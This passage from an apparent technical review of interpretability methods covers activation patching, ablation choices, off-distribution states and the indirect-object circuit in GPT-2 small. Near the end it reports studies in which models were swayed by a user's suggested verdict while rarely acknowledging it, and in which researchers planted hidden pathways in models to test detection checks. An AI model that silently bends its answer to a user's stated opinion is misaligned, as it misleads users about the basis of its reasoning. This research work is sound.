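| "The keys" | −2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "The locks" | −3 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

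With "The keys" as the base, the experiment isolates number. With "The locks", the identity component appears to account for a sixth of agreement, although it carries no information about number. Here the two causes are in different components. If a single component carried both, patching it would recover the whole effect under either pair, and we could not tell from the second pair how much of that was due to number. The remedy is to use pairs that change one thing at a time, "The key" with "The keys" for number and "The key" with "The lock" for identity.

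A well-studied case is indirect object identification, the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". If we change the last "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", which changes both the answer and its position, because "John" is the first name in the sentence. If we instead swap all the names, giving "Mary and John … Mary", the answer also becomes "John" but stays in second position. Only the second change can separate the identity of the answer from its position.

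Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of contrasting input changes which components patching finds. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified three "name mover" heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Patching found at most one of the three when Zhang and Nanda changed only the repeated name, but nearly every version of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

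Narrow pairs are best for finding out what a component does. To confirm a finished hypothesis about the whole mechanism, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a wide range of inputs that vary every factor in the hypothesis. In both cases, the result applies to the inputs the researcher used and may not extend to others.

### Noising and denoising

Either input can serve as the base. Researchers often call the input that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the contrasting one "corrupted". Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour comes back. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. The two methods can pick out different components, even though they use the same algorithm with the inputs exchanged.

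Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why they may not. Let components A and B feed a component C, and let all three be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, while an OR gate needs just one of them. Patching A alone gives these values of C:

| | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising A | 0 (not restored) | 1 (restored) |
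| Noising A | 0 (broken) | 1 (maintained) |

With the AND gate, denoising A does not restore the behaviour because B still has its corrupted value, but noising A breaks it. With the OR gate, denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A does not break it because B still has its clean value. Patching B instead of A gives the same results. A researcher who only denoised would therefore miss both inputs of the AND gate, and one who only noised would miss both inputs of the OR gate. OR gates occur in real networks as redundant components, which need separate methods.

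Denoising therefore tests whether a state is *sufficient to restore* the behaviour when everything not computed from it is corrupted, while noising tests whether the state is *necessary to maintain* the behaviour when everything not computed from it is clean. Neither result implies the other. In the mediation formulas, with the corrupted input as the base and the clean input as the source, the gain from denoising is the indirect effect, and the loss from noising is the total effect minus the direct effect. The two are equal exactly when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The AND gate is the case above with $\gamma = 1$, and the OR gate is the one with $\gamma = -1$.

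A component that denoising shows to be sufficient may still depend on other components. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a toy model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head does not. The head is still necessary, because the neuron's clean activation was computed using the head's output in the clean run. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as necessary.

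Noising matches the counterfactual claim more closely than denoising does when the goal is to explain an output that actually occurred. The model wrote "is" after "The key", and the claim is that it would have written "are" had the state been different, so the test has to start from the run on "The key". Denoising starts from the run on "The keys" and tests whether inserting the state from "The key" can produce "is" there. If only one of the two tests is positive, that is a clue to how the components combine.

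### Early results on gender bias and factual recall

Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to gender bias in GPT-2. In their worked example, the base input is "The nurse said that", the source input is "The man said that", and the output measure is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". This ratio is about 0.14 after "nurse" and 13.1 after "man". They define every effect as a proportional change, so the total effect is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the occupation as well as changing the gender, so the pair does not fully isolate gender.

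To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". They compared a continuation that fits the nurse ("was caring") with one that fits the farmer ("was screaming"). Patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all of them, and most of these 10 were in the middle layers. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which they call surprising in such a non-linear model.

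Individual neurons behaved very differently. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons summed to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together gave 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically. Part of the gap may come from their measure, which is based on a ratio of two probabilities. That ratio is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the logit difference without interacting. Each alone raises the ratio by 65%, so their individual effects sum to 6.5, but together they multiply the ratio by $e^5$, a proportional effect of about 147. The total effects in the attention experiments were far smaller (about 0.25 in GPT-2 small), and at that size adding and multiplying give nearly the same answer. Vig and colleagues report that their findings were robust to other measures,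 so the choice of measure may not account for the whole gap.

Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to investigate where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". They made the corrupted run by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors for the subject's words, rather than by using a second prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's word vectors. They then restored one clean state at a time, so the experiment is a case of denoising.

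Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. States just before the prediction also had large effects, as expected, but the strong early effect at the last subject token was new. At that token, MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

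Meng and colleagues added a test in which they restored a state but held the MLPs at that position to their corrupted values. This removed the effect of restoring states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect in higher layers. Holding attention to its corrupted values did not produce this pattern. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and they then edited those MLPs' weights. Whether such a result is a good guide to where to edit is a separate question.

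### How much depends on the corruption and the measure

Zhang and Nanda reran experiments of this kind with a matched prompt in place of random noise, so that the corrupted version of "The Eiffel Tower is in" was "The Colosseum is in". Across 145 pairs of factual prompts, the peak in GPT-2 XL's MLPs was two to five times higher with noise than with matched prompts. The clear peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent with matched prompts.

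Their explanation is that noise not only removes the subject but also puts the network into off-distribution states, which are internal states that no ordinary input produces. They tested this on indirect object identification. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Matched prompts kept this pattern but exchanged the roles of the two names. Noise split the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored a group of earlier heads that largely determine what the name movers do, the recovered fraction was 1.04 with matched prompts but 0.49 with noise. The noise had evidently disturbed something besides the information those earlier heads carry. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic problems in another model, matched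 prompts gave the sharper peak.

The output measure also affected the results. With matched factual prompts, the effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times as large as at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. Measuring by probability also missed one of the two heads in GPT-2 small that push down the correct name in indirect object identification. That name's average probability in the corrupted run was 0.03, so patching could lower the average by at most 0.03. Both heads stood out when measured by logit difference.

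A third detail was how many layers to restore at once. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers together. Zhang and Nanda repeated this with windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers and found peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Some of the extra effect may come from real interaction between layers, but that part should be attributed to the whole window rather than to its central layer.

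In the factual-recall experiments, corrupting inputs with noise, measuring probability and patching wide windows of layers each made the effect look more sharply localised than the alternative did. Zhang and Nanda recommend using matched prompts when available, measuring the logit difference, and patching single layers before trying windows. The evidence still supports a role for middle-layer MLPs in recalling facts, but the height of the original peak is poor evidence of how localised that role is.

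### How a suggestion influences a long answer

In all these studies, the model predicts one word or a short phrase. Reasoning models write long passages before they answer, and two runs of the same prompt soon diverge. To avoid this divergence, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, give the model two prompts, one with a certain sentence and one without it, each followed by the same response that the model has already written. They compare the model's next-token probabilities at every point in the response.

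The prompts describe a real ethical dispute and ask whether the author is in the wrong. Adding the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think" lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B-it from 76.2% to 72.6%, and that of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5%. A keyword search with manual checking found that 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses explicitly acknowledged the added sentence.

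Im and colleagues first trained a small auxiliary network to find where the suggestion acts. The network edited the residual stream at one layer so that the model would predict as if it had received the other prompt. The edits that mattered most were mostly at the closing question ("Is the author in the wrong?" and the answer instructions) and at filler tokens, which were whitespace in Gemma's responses and newlines and punctuation in DeepSeek's. Im and colleagues then tested these positions by patching in the model's own activations from the run with the other prompt.

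Because there was no natural foil, they measured KL divergence over the most likely next tokens. If $D$ is the average divergence between the two prompts' predictions and $L$ is the average divergence that remains after the patch, the recovery is $1 - L/D$. This is the same recovered fraction as before, with closeness to the source run's predictions as the output measure. Patching the filler tokens alone recovered 11.4% in Gemma, and patching the question alone recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching both groups together recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching random sets of the same number of tokens recovered less, by factors of about 2.3 to 8.1.

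The comparison with random tokens is good evidence that these positions carry some of the suggestion's influence. It is surprising that spaces and punctuation do this, and nobody would have learned it by reading the responses. Im and colleagues say the positions carry a substantial part of the influence, which seems too strong when more than 80% of the divergence remains.

The share may be smaller still when measured in logits, because KL divergence grows with the square of the logit differences when these are small. If a patch moved every logit the same fraction $f$ of the way towards its value in the source run, the recovery would be about $1 - (1 - f)^2$, so recoveries of 16.2% and 19.3% would correspond to moving roughly 8% and 10% of the way. Real patches won't move all logits equally, so these estimates are only a rough guide, but they show that the recovery percentages are not comparable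 with a recovered fraction of 0.16 or 0.19 in logit difference.

Low recovery could have several causes. The influence may be spread thinly over the hundreds of other tokens in a response. When the base prompt contains the suggestion, attention heads at unpatched positions can also still read it directly. The patched positions may have little effect unless other positions change too, as with the inputs to an AND gate. Even the trained edits, which could alter every position at their layer in whatever way worked best, recovered only 47.8% in DeepSeek. Averaging over the whole response could also hide a large effect at a few decisive words, and Im and colleagues do report that the patched positions sometimes change the final answer.

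For the same reasons, patching all the response tokens except the filler and the question wouldn't necessarily recover the remaining 80%. It might recover nearly everything or surprisingly little. If it recovered nearly everything, the positions that Im and colleagues identified would be largely unnecessary, even though they have an effect. If it recovered little, the two groups of positions would depend on each other. That experiment would need a measure closer to linear in the logits, because under KL divergence, missing a tenth of the logit change would lower the recovery by only about 1%.

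## Which value replaces the original state

When a researcher patches in a value from "The keys", the contrast on the cause side is explicit because the component had its singular value rather than its plural one. Many experiments have no natural second input, such as those on ordinary web text, and sometimes the researcher only wants to know whether a component matters at all. In these cases, researchers usually ablate the component, replacing its activation with a value meant to remove its information. That value is still a specific one, and it serves as $c^{*}$ in Schaffer's "$c$ rather than $c^{*}$". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, accordingly counts both patches and ablations as counterfactual interventions.

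### The common replacements

As before, $Z(x)$ is the component's activation on input $x$. Let $X'$ be an input drawn at random from some dataset, and let $\varepsilon$ be random noise.

| Method | Replacement for $Z(x)$ | What would the network do if the component … |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | contributed nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[Z(X')]$ | had its average value? |
| Resample ablation | $Z(X')$ | had its value from a random input? |
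| Added noise | $Z(x) + \varepsilon$ | had a blurred version of its actual value? |
| Optimal ablation | the constant $a^{*}$ that does least damage | had the best value that ignores the input? |
| Patching | $Z(s)$ | had its value from the chosen source input $s$? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish total from partial ablation. In a total ablation, the replacement value is statistically independent of the input and so carries no information about it. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Adding noise is partial because the original value is still in the sum. Patching from a matched prompt is also partial because that prompt was written to resemble the original.

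Suppose a component has the value 5 on "The key", a dataset mean of 4, and the value −5 on "The keys", and that it contributes to the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" with weight 1. Mean ablation lowers this difference by 1, zero ablation by 5, and patching in the value from "The keys" by 10. The results are consistent because each compares 5 with a different replacement value (4, 0 or −5). If nothing else influences the difference, "is" still has the higher logit after mean ablation, the logits are equal after zero ablation, and "are" has the higher logit after patching. Only the patch shows that the component explains "is" rather than "are". A researcher who ran only the mean ablation might have dismissed the component as minor.

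The mean also depends on the dataset. If the component takes only the values 5 and −5, a mean of 4 implies that nine prompts in ten have singular subjects. In a balanced dataset the mean would be 0, and mean ablation would give the same result as zero ablation. Resampling from the unbalanced dataset leaves the difference unchanged in nine draws out of ten and lowers it by 10 in the tenth, so its average effect is 1. Zero-mean noise of any size has an average effect of zero here because the component's influence is linear.

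*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the gap between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average. In the example, the activation of 5 is an average of 4 plus a deviation of 1. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Later layers receive the average on every input, like a fixed bias. Removing the average can do a lot of damage, but the average can't explain why the model chose "is" after "The key" and "are" after "The keys", because it is the same in both runs.

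There is also no general reason to treat zero as neutral, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Mueller makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as sparse features. When a component's mean is close to zero, replacing its value with zero or with the mean has nearly the same effect. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the drops in grammatical accuracy caused by the two methods had a correlation between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models with near-zero mean activations, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero.

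The choice can matter even more when a researcher keeps a few components and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), when only the identified components were removed, results under zero, mean and resample ablation differed by at most seven percentage points. Keeping only those components preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Zeros did better because they also removed everything that had counted against the prediction, not because of the components that remained.

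### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have performed without a given component. They identify two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the original value carried. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which either makes the network treat the input as a different one or conflicts with the information in other components, producing a combination that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures the component's contribution, so they look for the replacement that spoofs least.

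If $M(x)$ is the model's prediction and $M(x, a)$ its prediction with the component forced to $a$, the optimal constant is

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. Li and Janson find $a^{*}$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No total ablation can give a lower expected loss. The proof is short: a random replacement that ignores the input has an expected loss equal to an average of the losses of constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Since the optimal constant carries no information about the input either, they attribute any extra damage from another total ablation to spoofing.

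If "is" and "are" are the only words and nothing else affects the choice, the optimal constant under KL divergence for the component with values 5 and −5 is about 2.1. At that value, the model gives "is" a probability of 0.89, the average of its original predictions over the dataset. The measured effect on "The key" is then 2.9 logits, which differs from all three earlier answers.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation for the median attention head or MLP was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By Li and Janson's reasoning, at least two thirds of the loss under the three older methods was spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking produced by patching from a prompt with different names (rank correlation 0.907, against 0.590 for zero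 ablation and 0.825 for mean ablation).

They then repeated the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's word vectors with an optimised constant instead of adding noise to them. Restoring the attention outputs of layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, the best window of five layers recovered 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore blurred the location of the attention effect, but Zhang and Nanda had found that it exaggerated the peak in the MLPs compared with matched prompts, so the direction of its bias evidently varies.

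Optimal ablation answers Li and Janson's question well, but the contrastive question is different. A patch from "The keys" is deliberate spoofing. It inserts the false information that the subject is plural, and the researcher wants to measure the resulting switch to "are". Optimal ablation instead picks the value that changes the predictions least, and it doesn't specify an alternative output. The component also may never take the value $a^{*}$. In the example, $a^{*}$ is 2.1, but the component is only ever 5 or −5.

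### States that no input produces

Suppose two neurons encode an angle $\theta$, with $h_1 = \cos\theta$ and $h_2 = \sin\theta$. Their values lie on a circle of radius 1. If the angles are spread evenly, the mean is $(0, 0)$, the centre of the circle. Each neuron is at 0 on some ordinary inputs, but no input puts both at 0, so mean-ablating both neurons puts the network in an off-distribution state.

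That matters if something later in the network responds to it. Consider a later unit that computes

$$u = \max(0,\; 1 - |h_1| - |h_2|).$$

Everywhere on the circle, $|h_1| + |h_2|$ is at least 1, so $u$ is 0 on every input. Mean ablation moves the activation to the centre, where $u$ is 1. If $u$ promotes some word, the ablation will change the output partly by switching on a unit the network never uses, and the researcher will attribute the whole change to the missing angle.

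Taking replacement values from real inputs doesn't guarantee an ordinary state either. Patching only the second neuron of $(1, 0)$ with its value from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the centre. Patching both neurons together keeps the pair on the circle, but the rest of the network still reflects the base input, and the combination may be new.

Results are also harder to interpret when the replacement is far from the original state. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the interaction part of a measured indirect effect scales with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and is negligible when the model is nearly linear between the two. Mean ablation often changes the activation less than patching does, but it can still take a component outside its ordinary range. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*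 (2026), it did so for one name mover head on 8% of prompt pairs and for another on 40%.

### Divergent representations

The fullest treatment of the problem is by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Let $\mathcal{S}_K$ be the set of states that natural inputs of class $K$ produce at some layer. If an intervention is supposed to make the network treat its input as class $K$, the resulting state $\hat{h}$ is *divergent* when

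$$\hat{h} \notin \mathcal{S}_K.$$

Whether a state is divergent depends on the class the intervention was meant to produce. A state that is ordinary for plural subjects is divergent if the intended class was singular.

Grant and colleagues prove that such states are hard to avoid when patching individual neurons. They start with a disc of natural states, as in the circle example, where swapping one coordinate between two points on the edge can produce a state $\sqrt{2}$ radii from the centre. In general, repeated swaps always stay within the set of natural states only if every neuron can take each of its values regardless of the other neurons' values. The only convex sets that meet this condition are boxes aligned with the neuron axes, so any other convex set, such as a ball, allows some swap that leaves it.

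Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods, using the earth mover's distance between natural and altered states. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. The first method adds the difference between two groups' mean activations. The second passes an activation through a sparse autoencoder (the network that learns sparse features) and uses the reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new coordinates for a layer's activations and swaps some of them between inputs. The first two experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the third reproduced an earlier DAS study. For all three methods, altered states diverged from natural states more than natural states diverged from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

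#### Harmless divergence

Some changes to a state have no effect on later computation. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a change with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation $\psi$ and any set of states $X$ by defining the *behavioural null-space* as the set of changes $v$ such that $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$. Divergence within this null-space does not undermine claims about $\psi$ as a whole.

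In one of their examples, two variables vary together, and the later layers use only the sign of the second. Replacing the second variable's value with one of the same sign but a different size creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. This divergence can still mislead somebody who is studying the intermediate layers, because a change can alter those layers even if it cancels out by the final one.

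#### Hidden pathways

*Pernicious* divergence works through a hidden pathway: a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active, and affects behaviour, under an intervention. Grant and colleagues build a network with four inputs and three hidden units, which classifies an input as A if the hidden units' sum is positive. The third unit computes

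$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

Class A has two natural states, $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and class B has $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. Of the three units computed from the state, the third is 0 for all four. The difference between the class means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which sets the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two at 0. The network now outputs A, as intended, but entirely through a unit that no natural input activates. Adding the same vector to the second B state also produces A, but through the first unit, which natural A inputs do use. The same intervention can therefore work by the right mechanism on only some inputs.

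To confirm this, Grant and colleagues project the first altered state onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural states. The third unit turns off and the network no longer classifies the state as A. This check is less decisive than it seems, because no input produces the projected state either. That state is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the midpoint of the two natural A states, so the network misclassifies the average of class A. A weighted average of natural states can be off-distribution, like the centre of the circle.

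A second construction gives exactly the right answer for the wrong reason, and it uses a value from a real input. Let the output be

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

and suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every natural input, so that they always cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ matter. The base state $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives $y = 1$ and the source state $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives $y = -1$. Patching $h_2$ alone gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y = -1$. The recovered fraction is 1, for a neuron that plays no part in the natural decision. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, although it could arise where activations vary along few directions.

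#### Dormant behavioural changes

An altered state can also look safe in the contexts a researcher tests but change the output in others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the small network with a third possible answer, C, and a number $v_4$ supplied by the context. After the intervention on the first B state, the network answers A if $v_4$ is below 0.75 and C if it is above. Without the intervention, the network could not answer C while $v_4$ was below 1. A researcher who tested only contexts with $v_4 = 0.5$ would report that the intervention simply switches the answer to A. Ruling out every such change would require testing all possible contexts, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and testing interventions in varied contexts.

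#### Their proposed remedy

The remedy is to train the intervention to produce more natural states. For each swap, they collect natural states that have the variable values the altered state is supposed to have, and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. They then add a penalty, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, to the DAS objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL}\rVert^{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL}).$$

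The penalty is small when the altered state is close to the target and points in the same direction. It was tested in a 7-billion-parameter language model by measuring divergence and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Giving the penalty a small weight reduced divergence without reducing IIA.

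In a synthetic task, a small network sorts 18-number vectors into ten classes using two of the numbers, and the other sixteen are noise. Here they replaced the usual training objective with a version of the penalty that covers only the causal coordinates. The earth mover's distance along the two relevant features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA on held-out classes rose from 0.997 to 0.9988. They also trained on closely spaced classes and tested on widely spaced ones, and the reverse. The penalty improved accuracy on the unfamiliar group, and across 30 training runs the divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

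This is good evidence that divergence can be reduced without giving up much, and modest evidence that reducing it makes explanations more accurate. The penalty treats harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee the removal of hidden pathways. Its targets are also averages, so if the natural states that share a variable's value form a ring, the target lies in the empty middle, away from all of them.

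### When an unusual state is a fair test

Banning off-distribution states altogether would rule out the two-neuron experiment in the first section. That experiment showed that only one of the neurons affected the verb, but it depended on giving the neurons opposite values, which no input does. Woodward's definition doesn't require the state after an intervention to occur naturally, and the reason for intervening is often to break a correlation.

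Grant and colleagues agree that harm depends on the claim, and note that a researcher may want to push a state along a supposed null direction to test whether it is null. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, add that unusual later activity may be acceptable if the claim is only that some set of directions is sufficient to control the output. It is a problem if the claim is that the model itself uses those directions to choose its verb. That claim depends on whether the altered state changed the output through computations that also occur in ordinary runs.

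Measuring how far the altered state lies from natural ones doesn't establish whether a patch's result is misleading. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides a software check that flags patches far from the usual activations, then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. A genuine cause also has a large effect, so the second step can mislabel a sound result as pernicious.

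Liu and Chen show that the first step can fail too. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Liu and Chen scored each check by the probability that it would rate one of these interventions as more suspicious than a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The interventions that depended on planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes, plausibly because a planted pathway let a smaller change flip the model's choice.

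Their own check repeats the altered run but keeps every later MLP neuron at the final position within the range it shows in natural runs that give the same answer. If the answer depends on a neuron leaving that range, the logit difference shrinks. In the circle example, this would hold $u$ at 0 and remove its contribution. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that first moves the later activations towards natural combinations raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but stayed at chance for Qwen on the pronoun task.

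In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches and DAS swaps relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The same threshold had detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that worked through out-of-range neurons, but no more than 2.6% of those that worked through unusual combinations. The result therefore suggests that hidden pathways through out-of-range neurons are rare on simple grammatical tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about pathways through unusual combinations. Liu and Chen also didn't test zero or mean ablation, which don't take their replacement value from any single input.

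## Tracing effects through paths and circuits

Patching an early attention head measures the combined effect of what it writes directly into the final sum and what it does through dozens of later heads. Explaining how the head's state led to "is" requires separating these routes.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure one route at a time. The researcher picks a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. The method then takes four runs of the network:

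1. Run the base input and save every activation.
2. Run the source input and save every activation.
3. Run the base input again with the sender set to its source value and every other attention head frozen at its base value. Save the value that the receiver would take.
4. Run the base input once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the value saved in run 3. Let everything after it respond, and record the output.

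Freezing the other heads in run 3 stops the change from reaching the receiver through them. MLPs are not frozen, so a "direct" path here may still pass through MLPs.

Suppose a sender $h$ feeds another head $p$ and a receiver $r$, and the output is $y$:

$$p = h, \qquad r = h + p, \qquad y = r + p.$$

On the base input, $h = 1$, so $p = 1$, $r = 2$ and $y = 3$. On the source input, all four are 0. Patching $h$ in the ordinary way therefore lowers $y$ by 3. To patch only the path from $h$ to $r$, we set $h$ to 0 but hold $p$ at 1, which gives $r = 1$. Using this value of $r$ in an otherwise unchanged base run gives $y = 1 + 1 = 2$, a drop of 1. The other 2 units of the effect pass through $p$.

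### A circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues used this method to work out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time. The model outputs the correct name less often than that, presumably because another word can have a higher logit than both names. The correct name's average probability was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

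The source inputs used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar but have no single right answer.

The search started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the path from any of three heads to the final residual stream greatly lowered the logit difference. These heads are the name movers described earlier. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the state at a name's position and computed what each head would write if it attended only there. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference. These "negative name movers" lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

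Path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver identified four heads that make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues call these S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). They attend from the last word to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name. The S-inhibition heads' values depend on other heads that detect the repetition.

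| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push down the name they attend to |
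| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John" or the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching these heads' outputs from prompts in which one signal or both pointed to the wrong person. The normal logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when only the name signal was inverted, to −0.99 when only the position signal was, and to −3.16 when both were. The model therefore relies mostly on position. Writing $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{name}}$ for the two signals, each +1 if correct and −1 if inverted, the logit difference is roughly

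$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}.$$

These 26 heads form the circuit, a subgraph of the network claimed to carry out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis. They found that the model could still do the task when any one MLP other than the first was removed, but not when all the later ones were removed together.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

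To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages over three-name prompts from the same template. Let $F(M)$ be the model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the circuit's. They proposed three tests:

- A circuit is *faithful* if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- It is *complete* if, for every set of heads $K$ within the circuit, the circuit without $K$ performs like the model without $K$.
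- It is *minimal* if, for every head in the circuit, there is some set $K$ such that removing the head as well as $K$ changes the circuit's performance substantially.

Testing for completeness can reveal mechanisms that a faithful circuit leaves out. If a model has two identical mechanisms joined by an OR gate, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works using the other mechanism.

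The circuit did reasonably well on the first test, with a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, so it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. For minimality, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some setting. The circuit did worse on completeness. Wang and colleagues could not try every set $K$ because there are far too many. The gap stayed small when they chose heads at random or removed one whole type of head, but when they searched for the worst set, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

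A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a 13-head circuit, half the size of the full one, by leaving out the negative heads, the backup heads and a few less clear-cut ones. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Removing random sets of heads or whole types of head easily showed that it was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the worst-case search.

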